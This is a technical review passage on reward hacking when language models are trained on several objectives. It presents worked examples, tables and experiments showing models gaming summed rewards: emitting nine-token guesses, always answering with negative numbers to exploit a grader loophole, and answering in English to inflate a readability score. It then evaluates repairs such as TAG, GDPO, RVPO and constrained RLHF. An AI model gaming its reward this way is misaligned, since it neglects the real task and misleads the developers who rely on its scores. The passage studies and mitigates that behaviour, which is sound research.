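Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI. They start from five assumptions, which they call axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions, which correspond to objectives here.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The model responds to the evaluation.
- The model has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among the objectives.
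- Tools that work together create new dimensions of quality, because the model can use each tool well and still combine them badly.

They also assume that the model behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. The effective weight on an objective is

λ · (its weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) · (its true value)

where λ is the share of behaviour that the reward drives. The rest of the behaviour reflects what the designer wants, which is a generous assumption. An unmonitored objective has a reward weight of zero, so only the second term remains.

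Suppose there are three objectives of equal value, the reward weights are 1.5, 1 and 0, and λ is 0.8. The quality of each objective is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The best split gives each objective a third. With square roots, the model's effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight:

| Objective | Reward weight | Effective weight | Best effort | Model's effort | Best quality | Model's quality |
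|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.333 | 0.653 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.013 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.50 |

The unmonitored objective loses nearly all its effort, and total quality falls 13% short of the best possible. Wang and Huang prove that an unmonitored objective never gets more than its ideal effort, and normally gets less. It has the lowest effective weight relative to its true value, so if it got more than its ideal effort, every other objective would too, and total effort would exceed the limit.

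Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective weight to true value the distortion index, which is 1.4, 1 and 0.2 for the three objectives here. They propose calculating it before deployment to predict which objectives a model will neglect, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a version based on how many tests cover each objective. The ranking is useful, but Wang and Huang are wrong to claim that a monitored objective with an index above 1 gets more than its ideal effort. The effort depends on how the objective's index compares with the others. With indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.2, the first objective's effort falls from the ideal 0.333 to 0.118, because so much goes to the second.

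### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one objective, then 5 tools give 15 objectives, 20 give 210 and 100 give 5,050. A developer who can check three objectives per tool covers all of them with 5 tools, 29% with 20 and 6% with 100. In general, coverage tends to zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

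This argument is based on the number of objectives and ignores how much each one matters. It also assumes that developers check objectives one at a time, but a single test of whether the agent finished the task could reflect many of them at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one dimension. But in their own model, a single score that added up every objective at its true value would cause no distortion, though such a score is difficult to build.

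Lower coverage does not always mean a greater loss, because the loss also depends on how strongly the reward favours what it covers. If λ is still 0.8 and the reward covers one objective at its true value, total quality falls 25% short of the best possible when there are six equally valuable objectives, but only 7% short when there are a hundred. In the second case, most of the effort still goes to the other 99, which all have the same effective weight. If the developer then raises the weight on the covered objective to 100, the shortfall grows to 88%.

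### Why one loss has no limit and the other does

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, utility can fall as far as the floors allow. In Wang and Huang's, an objective's quality can't drop below zero, so the loss can't exceed the value of the best outcome. Wang and Huang write that hacking becomes more severe "without bound" as tools multiply, but they prove only that the uncovered share of objectives approaches 100%.

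The models also differ in that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system maximizes only its reward, while Wang and Huang's gives some weight to the designer's goals. But the loss is limited even without that weight. If λ is 1 in the worked example, so that only the reward matters, total quality falls from 1.50 to 1.39. Even if all the effort went to one objective, total quality would still be 1.

Which model fits better depends on how much harm neglecting a goal can do. A medical answer that leaves out a useful tip costs the patient only the value of that tip, but one that recommends a dangerous treatment can be far worse than no answer. An agent that acts on its own may have even more ways to do damage.

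### Shared skills, spare effort and the starting point

Both models assume that objectives compete. The results can change a great deal if work on one objective also helps another. Suppose that in the worked example, half the effort spent on objective 1 also counts towards objective 3. The trained model then spends nothing directly on objective 3, but its quality there rises from 0.12 to 0.59, and total quality is within 0.2% of the best possible. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links weaken their result, but note that some shortfall remains if the links are imperfect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof relies on being able to free resources by lowering an unmentioned attribute. That step could fail if lowering it made the mentioned attributes harder to achieve.

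Spare resources also matter. In Neth's example, a system that starts with both attributes at 2 can raise x to 4 without touching y, which raises utility from 4 to 6. After that, it has to lower y, and utility falls to 4.25. Stopping at the right time would capture most of the possible gain. In Wang and Huang's model, effort carries no penalty, so the AI always uses all of it. If effort were penalized and had no fixed limit, a higher reward for objective 1 would not reduce the effort spent on objective 3. That effort would fall only if training reduced the weight the AI already gives objective 3, as the (1 − λ) in their formula implies.

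Wang and Huang compare the trained model with an ideal one, but a developer may care more about whether training improved the model. Suppose the untrained model splits its effort evenly but is half as efficient as the ideal model, so it achieves what the ideal model would with a total effort of 0.5. Training then raises its total quality from 1.22 to 1.50, even though quality on objective 3 falls from 0.41 to 0.12. Training is worthwhile here unless objective 3 is something like safety that the developer can't trade away.

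*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about what the designer wants, however small, some reward containing only that much can improve on an uninformed policy, as long as a penalty keeps the new policy close enough to the uninformed one. The paper also proves that without such restraint, a very capable system needs a reward with an enormous amount of information to avoid catastrophe. This second proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the others, which is pessimistic about what a reward model can learn.

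### From proofs to training runs

A proof can show that a safety argument fails. Skalse and colleagues' theorem, for example, shows that a developer can't assume a reward is safe just because it is a simplified version of what they want. Proofs can also identify what to measure, such as whether objectives share resources and how bad the neglected ones can get. But these proofs mostly describe which policies exist, or where a system ends up if it maximizes its reward. Real training starts from a particular model, takes a limited number of steps and usually stops well before the maximum.

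Real training can also reward good behaviour only when the agent produces it. Some good behaviour is rare, such as the correct triage decisions among GRPO's sampled answers. Wang and Huang's theoretical model leaves this out, so an agent can neglect a hard objective even if the distortion index marks it as safe.

Wang and Huang predict that giving the same model more tools will further reduce its quality on objectives that the evaluation leaves out. Researchers can test this, but they would need a reference evaluation of those objectives for each number of tools.

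## Experiments that add the rewards together

Experiments confirm that training can neglect a hard objective in favor of easier ones, even when the reward measures the hard one accurately. Researchers trained language models on the sum of several scores, usually one for correctness and others for easier goals, such as brevity or tidy formatting. In many of these runs, the total score rose while the model got worse at its main task.

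As in the example of the baby with a fever, a weighted sum can give a good answer and a bad one the same total, or favour the bad one. Suppose a maths answer gets yes-or-no scores for correctness, format and length, each with a weight of 1. A correct answer that is too long and in the wrong format gets 1 point. A wrong answer that is too long but in the right format also gets 1, and a wrong answer that meets both the length and format rules gets 2.

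GRPO's standardization can remove even a difference in total reward. *GDPO* gives an example with two answers to a question, where one answer scores 0 and the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one objective or both.

### Why the easy reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, proved that treating two rewards equally can be enough to make a policy abandon the harder one. Their model has a single question and two yes-or-no rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy can do nothing useful, which earns neither reward, or take one of two actions:

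- The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward. It also earns the primary reward with probability η, which they call the compatibility of the two rewards.
- The hard action earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, the primary success rate, and otherwise earns nothing.

With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the easy action has the higher total:

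| Action | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Hard | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The easy action is correct 10% of the time and the hard one 91%, but the easy one earns 0.09 more reward. In general, this difference in reward is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. The theorem covers any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, gives more for one success than for none, and never gives less for two successes than for one. Under any such rule, GRPO's average update leads the policy to choose the easy action every time, whatever it did at the start.

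Early results can make training look as if it is working when it isn't. In one simulation, the policy began by choosing the hard action 45% of the time and the easy one 5%. Training first made the hard action more common, because it earned more reward than doing nothing, and only later replaced it with the easy one.

The policy in this model maximizes the reward it was given, so the outcome is a failure only if the developer cares more about the primary objective. If the developer's true weights are 0.9 for the primary reward and 0.1 for the auxiliary one, the hard action is worth 0.83 and the easy one 0.19. The theorem describes only the average update for one question, without random variation or learning shared between questions, and it assumes that the easy action always earns its reward.

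### Short answers and fast programs

Li and colleagues then trained real models on mathematics and programming problems. The auxiliary reward was for mathematics answers under 200 tokens and for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Pass@4 is the chance that the model solves a new problem in at least one of four attempts. MO-GRPO and TAG are two of the repairs discussed below.

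| Training reward | Maths pass@4 | Mean answer length (tokens) | Code pass@4 | Mean running time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.459 | 383 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.593 | 486 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0.220 | 9 | 0.350 | 63 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.372 | 49 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.595 | 434 |

The model trained on the sum of the maths rewards stopped reasoning and gave answers of about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. The model trained on the sum of the programming rewards wrote fast programs that were often wrong, and it solved fewer problems than before training.

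In mathematics the guessing model still beat the untrained one, but this comparison is not very informative because the experiment cut every answer off at 512 tokens. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so many of them probably ended before reaching a result, whereas the guesses were complete and about one in five was right. Training on the sum did less damage in a run where a 30-billion-parameter model could write up to 4,096 tokens and earned the brevity reward for staying under 512. The model's accuracy was 58% when trained on the sum, 66% with TAG and 71% when trained on correctness alone.

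Not every model ended up guessing. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within a 128-token limit when trained on the sum of the rewards, and its accuracy stayed at 55% or more. Training on correctness alone raised its accuracy to 77%.

The same researchers also tried an auxiliary reward for giving a negative number as the final answer. No developer would want this reward, but it imitates a loophole in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. Qwen3-4B trained on the sum of the two rewards gave negative answers every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. The 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as with correctness-only training for most of the run, but then its accuracy dropped to 4%.

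Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar collapse step by step in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths, using the sum of its scores for correctness, format and length as the reward. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2.

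The length score gave full marks to any answer of up to 2,800 tokens, so the model didn't have to write short answers. But a short answer is a safe way to meet both easy objectives, because long reasoning can hit the 3,000-token limit before the model closes the tags that the format requires. Once short, well-formatted wrong answers are common, training has few correct ones to reinforce. If every problem were equally hard, nearly half of all groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer at 9% accuracy.

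### Which score to judge by

Yuan and colleagues tested their models on three sets of competition problems. They compared equal weights with their own method, AMRP, which changes the weights during training, and with two versions of an earlier method called DRBO. One version of DRBO gives more weight to scores that are improving quickly, and the other to scores that are low. The averages for Qwen3-4B, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

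| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring improving scores | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP had the highest accuracy and the lowest average of any trained model. The average is a poor measure here because it is the same as the reward used in equal-weight training. Equal-weight training therefore looks very successful by the average, even though it reduced the model's accuracy by a third.

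Ranking the methods by accuracy alone also favours one goal over the others. On the figures in the table, AMRP beats equal weights only if accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the overall score, with the rest split evenly between format and length. It beats the better version of DRBO only if accuracy counts for more than about 73%. That much weight may be reasonable for a maths tutor whose pupils read the answers themselves, but perhaps not for software that needs to find the answer between the right tags, since AMRP's model got the format wrong 30% of the time. A developer should decide how much accuracy counts before seeing the results. Accuracy and the overall average didn't conflict for the other model in the experiment, DeepSeek-Math-7B, where AMRP had the highest score on both.

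### Changing the weights

The obvious fix is to give correctness more weight. When Yuan and colleagues made its weight twice that of format or length, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 45.9, still ten points below the untrained model. *GDPO* reports that cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model's answers exceeded a 4,000-token limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

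Li and colleagues also tried weighting correctness at 0.9 and the auxiliary reward at 0.1. Qwen3-4B still collapsed with the brevity reward. With the reward for negative answers, the same weights prevented collapse in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which ended with a pass@4 of 0.040.

One reason is that GRPO can cancel the weight. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and one of them is short. If brevity has a weight of w, the short answer gets a reward of w and the rest get 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short answer has an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. The weight matters only in groups that contain a correct answer, which are rare when the model is seldom right, as with the triage decisions.

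A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so a small weight stays small. In the two-action model, it leads to the hard action whenever the auxiliary weight is less than ρ times the primary one. Ordinary GRPO has no such reliable threshold. With ρ at 0.3, η at 0 and a policy that already favoured the easy action, the simulation ended with the easy action even when its weight was a thousandth of the other. Li and colleagues trained real models with Dr. GRPO only at equal weights, where it collapsed as the theory predicts. They did not test it with a small auxiliary weight, which is the more promising combination. Skipping the division also has risks, as in a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* where a model trained that way never learned the required format.

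A drift penalty did not help much. At a strength of 0.01 it failed to stop the collapse, and at 1 it kept the models close to their starting point, so accuracy barely improved. For geometric reasons, no weighted sum can reach some points on the Pareto front, but the problem here arises earlier, in how GRPO applies the weights.

### Normalizing each reward

Even at equal weights, a score that varies more has more influence. If two scores are unrelated and one varies five times as much as the other, its correlation with the GRPO advantage is 0.98, and that of the other score is 0.20. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, deal with this by standardizing each score within the group before adding them:

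advantage = sum over all scores of (score − group mean of that score) / group standard deviation of that score

Both correlations in the example then become 0.71.

The MO-GRPO paper tested its method on English-to-Japanese translation with two rewards: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability formula whose scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to reply in simple English, and the formula, designed for Japanese, could rate such a reply at 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, a judge not used in training, preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. With MO-GRPO, it preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time, and neither reward score fell.

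Fixing the faulty score worked nearly as well. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO produced something other than Chinese 69% of the time. After the researchers added a penalty for using the wrong language, this fell to 1%, and the judge preferred the trained model 72% of the time, up from 33%. MO-GRPO with the same penalty reached 74%.

The GDPO method also standardizes each score separately, then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch of questions. In the earlier example with two answers, it gives an answer that meets both objectives twice the advantage of one that meets only one. In the maths runs in *GDPO*, the model still learned the easier reward first. Under both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, learned to stay under 4,000 tokens within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness recovered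 more under GDPO. Accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, and GDPO also left fewer answers over the limit. Qwen3-4B lost accuracy under both methods, falling from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO.

Li and colleagues found MO-GRPO no better than a plain sum because their rewards were both yes-or-no scores, so neither had a larger scale for normalization to correct. In a group with one long correct answer and seven short wrong ones, a plain sum gives all eight a total of 1 and an advantage of zero. MO-GRPO gives the correct answer +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for length, which also add up to zero, so neither method reinforces the only correct answer.

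The length limits also differed greatly. Before training, Qwen3-4B kept 89% of its answers under 4,000 tokens on MATH, an easier test than AIME. In the experiments with a 200-token target, it met the target about 1% of the time. Correct answers that also earned the length reward were therefore probably much more common in the GDPO runs, which corresponds to a higher η in the two-action model. The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, but simulations suggest that its outcome depends heavily on η. With ρ at 0.9 and eight answers per group, MO-GRPO moved to the easy action when η was below about 0.18. Above that, it could keep the hard action if the policy initially favoured that action.

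The training algorithm also affects the results. With equal weights on correctness, format and length, Yuan and colleagues got an average accuracy of 37.5 with GRPO, 52.5 with GDPO and 54.3 with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer with a learned prediction of its reward instead of with other answers. Switching from GRPO to PPO therefore helped about as much as normalizing the scores with GDPO, but both results are from single runs and below the untrained model's 55.9.

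### Penalizing uneven scores

Even after normalization, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average of the standardized scores with a soft minimum:

advantage = −(1/k) · ln(average of e^(−k·Z))

Here Z is an answer's standardized score on one objective, and the average is over all objectives. When k is close to zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, as in GDPO. As k grows, the result approaches the answer's lowest score. For example, if one answer has standardized scores of 1 and 1 and another has 2.5 and −0.5, both average 1. The formula gives the first answer 1 at any k, but it gives the second 0.48 when k is 0.5 and −0.15 when k is 2.

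They trained models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 rubric criteria that a language model judge graded separately. They then tested the models on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in the training reward. The table shows mean scores over five runs at the end of training. In the first column, the judge gave each answer one overall grade instead of grading the criteria separately.

| Model size | One overall grade | GDPO | RVPO |
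|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.072 | 0.111 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.217 |

RVPO beat GDPO at every size, mainly because it lost less of its progress late in training. The differences were smaller at the best point in each run. At 14 billion parameters, the best scores were 0.254 for RVPO, 0.242 for the overall grade and 0.207 for GDPO. At 7 billion parameters, the overall grade finished slightly ahead of RVPO. Scores varied widely between runs. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k using HealthBench results for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the other two sizes are the fairer test.

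In a single comparison at 7 billion parameters, RVPO improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context but made communication and instruction-following somewhat worse. This is the intended effect, since GDPO's models did far better on communication than on completeness. In a tool-use task with only two rewards, RVPO learned the required format faster than GDPO but ended with about the same accuracy.

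Setting k too high can do harm. When Li and colleagues used the strict minimum of the raw correctness and brevity scores as the reward, Qwen3-4B again collapsed into guessing. Under that rule, a correct answer over 200 tokens earns nothing, so training reinforces only short answers that happen to be right.

A soft minimum also gives extra influence to a score that is low because the judge is unreliable. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's scores with random noise, RVPO gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and a strict minimum gave it 2.10 times. HealthBench results barely changed, but this test used random errors, not systematic ones that a policy could learn to exploit.

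### Adapting the weights during training

AMRP recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each objective, it multiplies three numbers:

- shortfall = softplus(5 × (average of all objectives' mean scores − this objective's mean score))
- volatility = 1 + standard deviation of this score / its mean
- progress = softplus(−5 × recent change in the mean)

The softplus function, ln(1 + e^x), is a smooth curve that stays near zero for very negative x and approaches x when x is large. AMRP then scales the products so that the weights average 1. An objective gets more weight if it is behind the others, unstable, or not improving.

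Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 95% meet the format rules, 95% meet the length limit, and none of these figures is changing. These formulas then give correctness a weight of about 2.78, and format and length 0.11 each. A wrong answer that meets the format and length rules gets a total reward of 0.22, while a correct answer that breaks both gets 2.78. With equal weights of 1, they would get 2 and 1.

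AMRP still relies on GRPO's standardization, so in a group with no correct answers, a small weight on format has the same effect as a large one. Changing the weights may have worked better here than in the experiments on brevity and negative answers because such groups were probably less common. Qwen3-4B could already solve more than half of the benchmark problems that Yuan and colleagues used, whereas it started at about 5% under the 512-token limit.

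AMRP helped more when the objectives competed more. On questions that required cited sources, one Llama model trained with equal weights cited well but often failed to answer. Using AMRP instead raised its correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. AMRP gained less than one point on average when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were closely correlated and all scored by the same reward model.

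The maths result is less secure than it looks, because it comes from one run and AIME, where AMRP gained most, has only 30 different problems. When Yuan and colleagues varied the method's settings, average accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7. The headline result is the 60.7, while the 54.5 is slightly below the untrained model's score, though still far above the score with equal weights. The formulas also can't distinguish a neglected objective from one that is impossible or badly measured. If a faulty judge marked every answer down, AMRP would give that judge more weight.

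### Crediting the extras only when the answer is right

The most direct repair is to give no credit for brevity unless the answer is correct. Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. With one primary and one auxiliary reward, each 0 or 1, the formula is

reward = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. In the two-action model with η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the easy action now earns 0.10 on average and the hard one 0.505. They prove that GRPO's average update then leads to the hard action from any starting point, as long as λ and ρ are above zero and η is below 1. A group with no correct answers gives every answer a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from it instead of learning to be brief.

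On Qwen3-4B, TAG kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training in mathematics, with answers 44% shorter. In programming it kept all of the accuracy, and the programs ran about 11% faster. Training for brevity reduced accuracy more in the Llama models, which scored 63% to 66% with TAG and 77% with correctness alone. When the researchers combined the rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, Qwen3-4B solved 45% of problems in one attempt with TAG, compared with 2% with the plain sum and 50% with correctness alone.

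Before TAG, *GDPO* had tested a gated length reward, which counted only for correct answers, and credited earlier work with the idea. When both rewards are yes-or-no, adding this reward to the correctness score gives the same rule as TAG with λ at 1, apart from a constant factor that GRPO removes. Gating raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, so gating can be combined with normalization. However, more answers exceeded the 4,000-token limit, 29% instead of 2% with GRPO and 12% instead of 0.2% with GDPO. Gating also made weights more useful, because lowering the weight on the length reward steadily relaxed the limit.

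TAG adds a way to choose the primary reward. The developer briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward alone and picks the reward that causes the least drift per token. The idea is that an easily exploited reward pulls the model towards strange behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering everything with the same negative number. Correctness caused the least drift in every setting, and the auxiliary rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee that a reward reflects what the developer wants, and most developers will already know that they care more about correct answers than short ones.

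Gating suits objectives such as brevity, which have no value when the answer is wrong. But a safety warning can be valuable even in a wrong answer. If a developer gated safety on correctness in the example of the baby with a fever, a wrong answer that listed the emergency signs would score the same as one that told the parent not to worry. Gating also makes the whole reward depend on the primary check, so an answer that wrongly passes it can earn the bonuses too.

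None of these repairs can make up for a missing score. Weights, normalization, soft minimums, gates and rebalanced rubric criteria all work on the scores the developer supplies. In the programming experiments, for example, no score measured whether a person could read and maintain the code, so TAG would give full marks to a fast, correct program that nobody could understand. In the Chinese translation runs, the penalty for using the wrong language was a different kind of fix, because it added a direct check that the reward had lacked.

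## Experiments that set a limit on one objective

Constrained optimization raises one score as far as possible while keeping another within a set limit. This lets a developer state a requirement directly instead of guessing which weights in a weighted sum will produce the behaviour they want. For example, a developer could maximize correctness while requiring 90% of answers to stay under 4,000 tokens. Once the model meets that target, shortening more answers brings no extra reward. A developer could also maximize helpfulness while keeping the share of harmful answers below 5%. The main objective can still get worse under a limit, as Li, Woo and colleagues found when a constrained method also lost correctness. A limit also works only as well as the developer can measure what it limits.

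### A price that adjusts itself

Researchers usually treat the limited score as a cost. The problem is then to

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the reward, C is the cost, d is the limit, and E means the average over the policy's answers. The standard approach combines these into one quantity, called the Lagrangian:

E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, acts as a price on each unit of cost and is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. It first updates the policy to raise the Lagrangian at the current price, and then updates the price:

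new λ = max(0, λ + α · (E[C] − d))

Here α is the step size. The penalty weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose a policy can respond to risky questions with a careful answer, which earns a reward of 2, or a harmful one, which earns 3.5. A harmful answer has a cost of 1 and a careful one has a cost of 0, so the average cost is the share of harmful answers. The limit is 0.05, α is 10, and λ starts at 1. With invented figures for the harmful share, three updates might go like this:

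| Update | Harmful share | Change in λ | New λ | Reward minus price for a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10 × (0.12 − 0.05) = +0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8% | 10 × (0.08 − 0.05) = +0.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3% | 10 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

At the starting value of λ, a harmful answer scores 2.5 after the penalty, so training favours it over the careful answer. The first update lowers that score to 1.8, and harmful answers start to become less common. By the third update, their share is below the limit and λ begins to fall. Both stop changing only when λ is 1.5 and exactly 5% of answers are harmful.

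The value at which the penalty weight settles, 1.5, also measures how much the limit reduces the reward. Raising the limit from 5% to 6% would increase the average reward by 1.5 × 0.01, or 0.015.

For any fixed value of the Lagrange multiplier, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, so the policy update can have the same problems as other weighted sums, including those that GRPO's standardization causes. The constraint adds a rule for changing the multiplier until the model meets a stated target.

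### Separate judgements of help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models trained on human preferences. In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two answers is better overall, which is confusing when the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. Dai, Pan and colleagues instead had crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

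The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model. The labels set the zero point of the cost score, so that unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below. Ideally, every answer would score zero or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the researchers set a weaker requirement, a limit on the average cost. Nine answers that score −4 and one that scores +6 average −3, so a policy could meet a limit of −3 even if one answer in ten was harmful.

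The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers and judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy with PPO. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to draw harmful answers from the latest model and added those prompts to the training set. They updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero and makes it change slowly. In the first round λ started at 1, and an average cost 2 units above the limit would have raised it to about 1.02 in one update.

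Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Because people made these judgements, the improvement was not just better scores from the cost model. But the prompts and preference data also changed between rounds, so the gains don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

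A comparison with fixed weights tests the constraint more directly. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated them below those of Safe RLHF, the constrained method. They tested no weights between 1 and 2, so a better fixed weight may exist. Even so, Safe RLHF reached a good balance without a search over weights.

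### Stopping a score where it is no longer useful

Limits can also stop training from pushing a useful score too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches what the person in the transcript said, allowing for synonyms. The intent score measures whether the line serves the same purpose as the original, such as asking a question or giving information.

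Their reference evaluation averaged six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the original wording and three of diversity. They chose measures that would show over-optimization and did not try to imitate human ratings. When they trained on METEOR or intent alone, the reference evaluation rose and then fell, as it does with single reward models. They call the turning point a proxy point.

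The two scores are correlated, so the best stopping point for one depends on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the reference results and looked for its highest point. In their main experiments, they set targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, and trained the policy to reach exactly these scores while staying as close as possible to the starting model. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative, so training pushes a score back down if it overshoots.

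This method beat fixed weights, even though tuning the weights took as many training runs as finding the targets. A version that set only minimum scores did nearly as well, although its intent score kept rising past the target. A version that maximized both scores up to a cap did worse, probably because its training was less stable. When training ran three times as long, the policy with exact targets held up better than the one with fixed weights.

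The targets had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% sped up progress at first but made the final result worse, and raising them by 10% pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for targets within a single run of twice the usual length. They checked the reference evaluation at each new pair of targets and moved towards the better ones. This took far less training in total, but some searches settled on a pair that was better than those near it without being the best overall.

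*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits keep the policy too close to its starting point because they ignore which answers the reward model can judge reliably. In the paper's tests, a reward model agreed with a stronger one on 76% of comparisons when the answers used only tokens that its training data supported in that context, and on 58% for other answers. The proposed method therefore penalizes unsupported tokens and leaves the policy otherwise free to explore. The paper reports that this method gave better results than the others it tested.

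### Unstable multipliers and fixed penalties

The multiplier and the policy each change in response to the other, so both can oscillate. In the earlier example, only 3% of answers are harmful after the third round, but λ is still 1.8, so training keeps making harmful answers rarer. If λ then falls below 1.5, they become more common again.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) show in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that such swings can grow. In a simple version of their example, x and y are the distances of the policy and the multiplier from their ideal values. Each update adds 0.1·y to x and subtracts 0.1·x from y. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the first update gives x = 1 and y = −0.1, so the overall distance rises from 1 to about 1.005. After 100 updates it is about 1.64. For the standard method, theory generally guarantees a good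 result only for the average of all the policies produced during training, but developers release the last one.

Their remedy is to predict the next policy and multiplier, then calculate the real update from those predictions. In the example, this step gives x = 0.99 and y = −0.1, which reduces the distance to 0.995. They prove that the final policy converges to the best one if training can choose any policy. For a neural network, it gets close, with an error that depends on how good the estimates are and what the network can represent.

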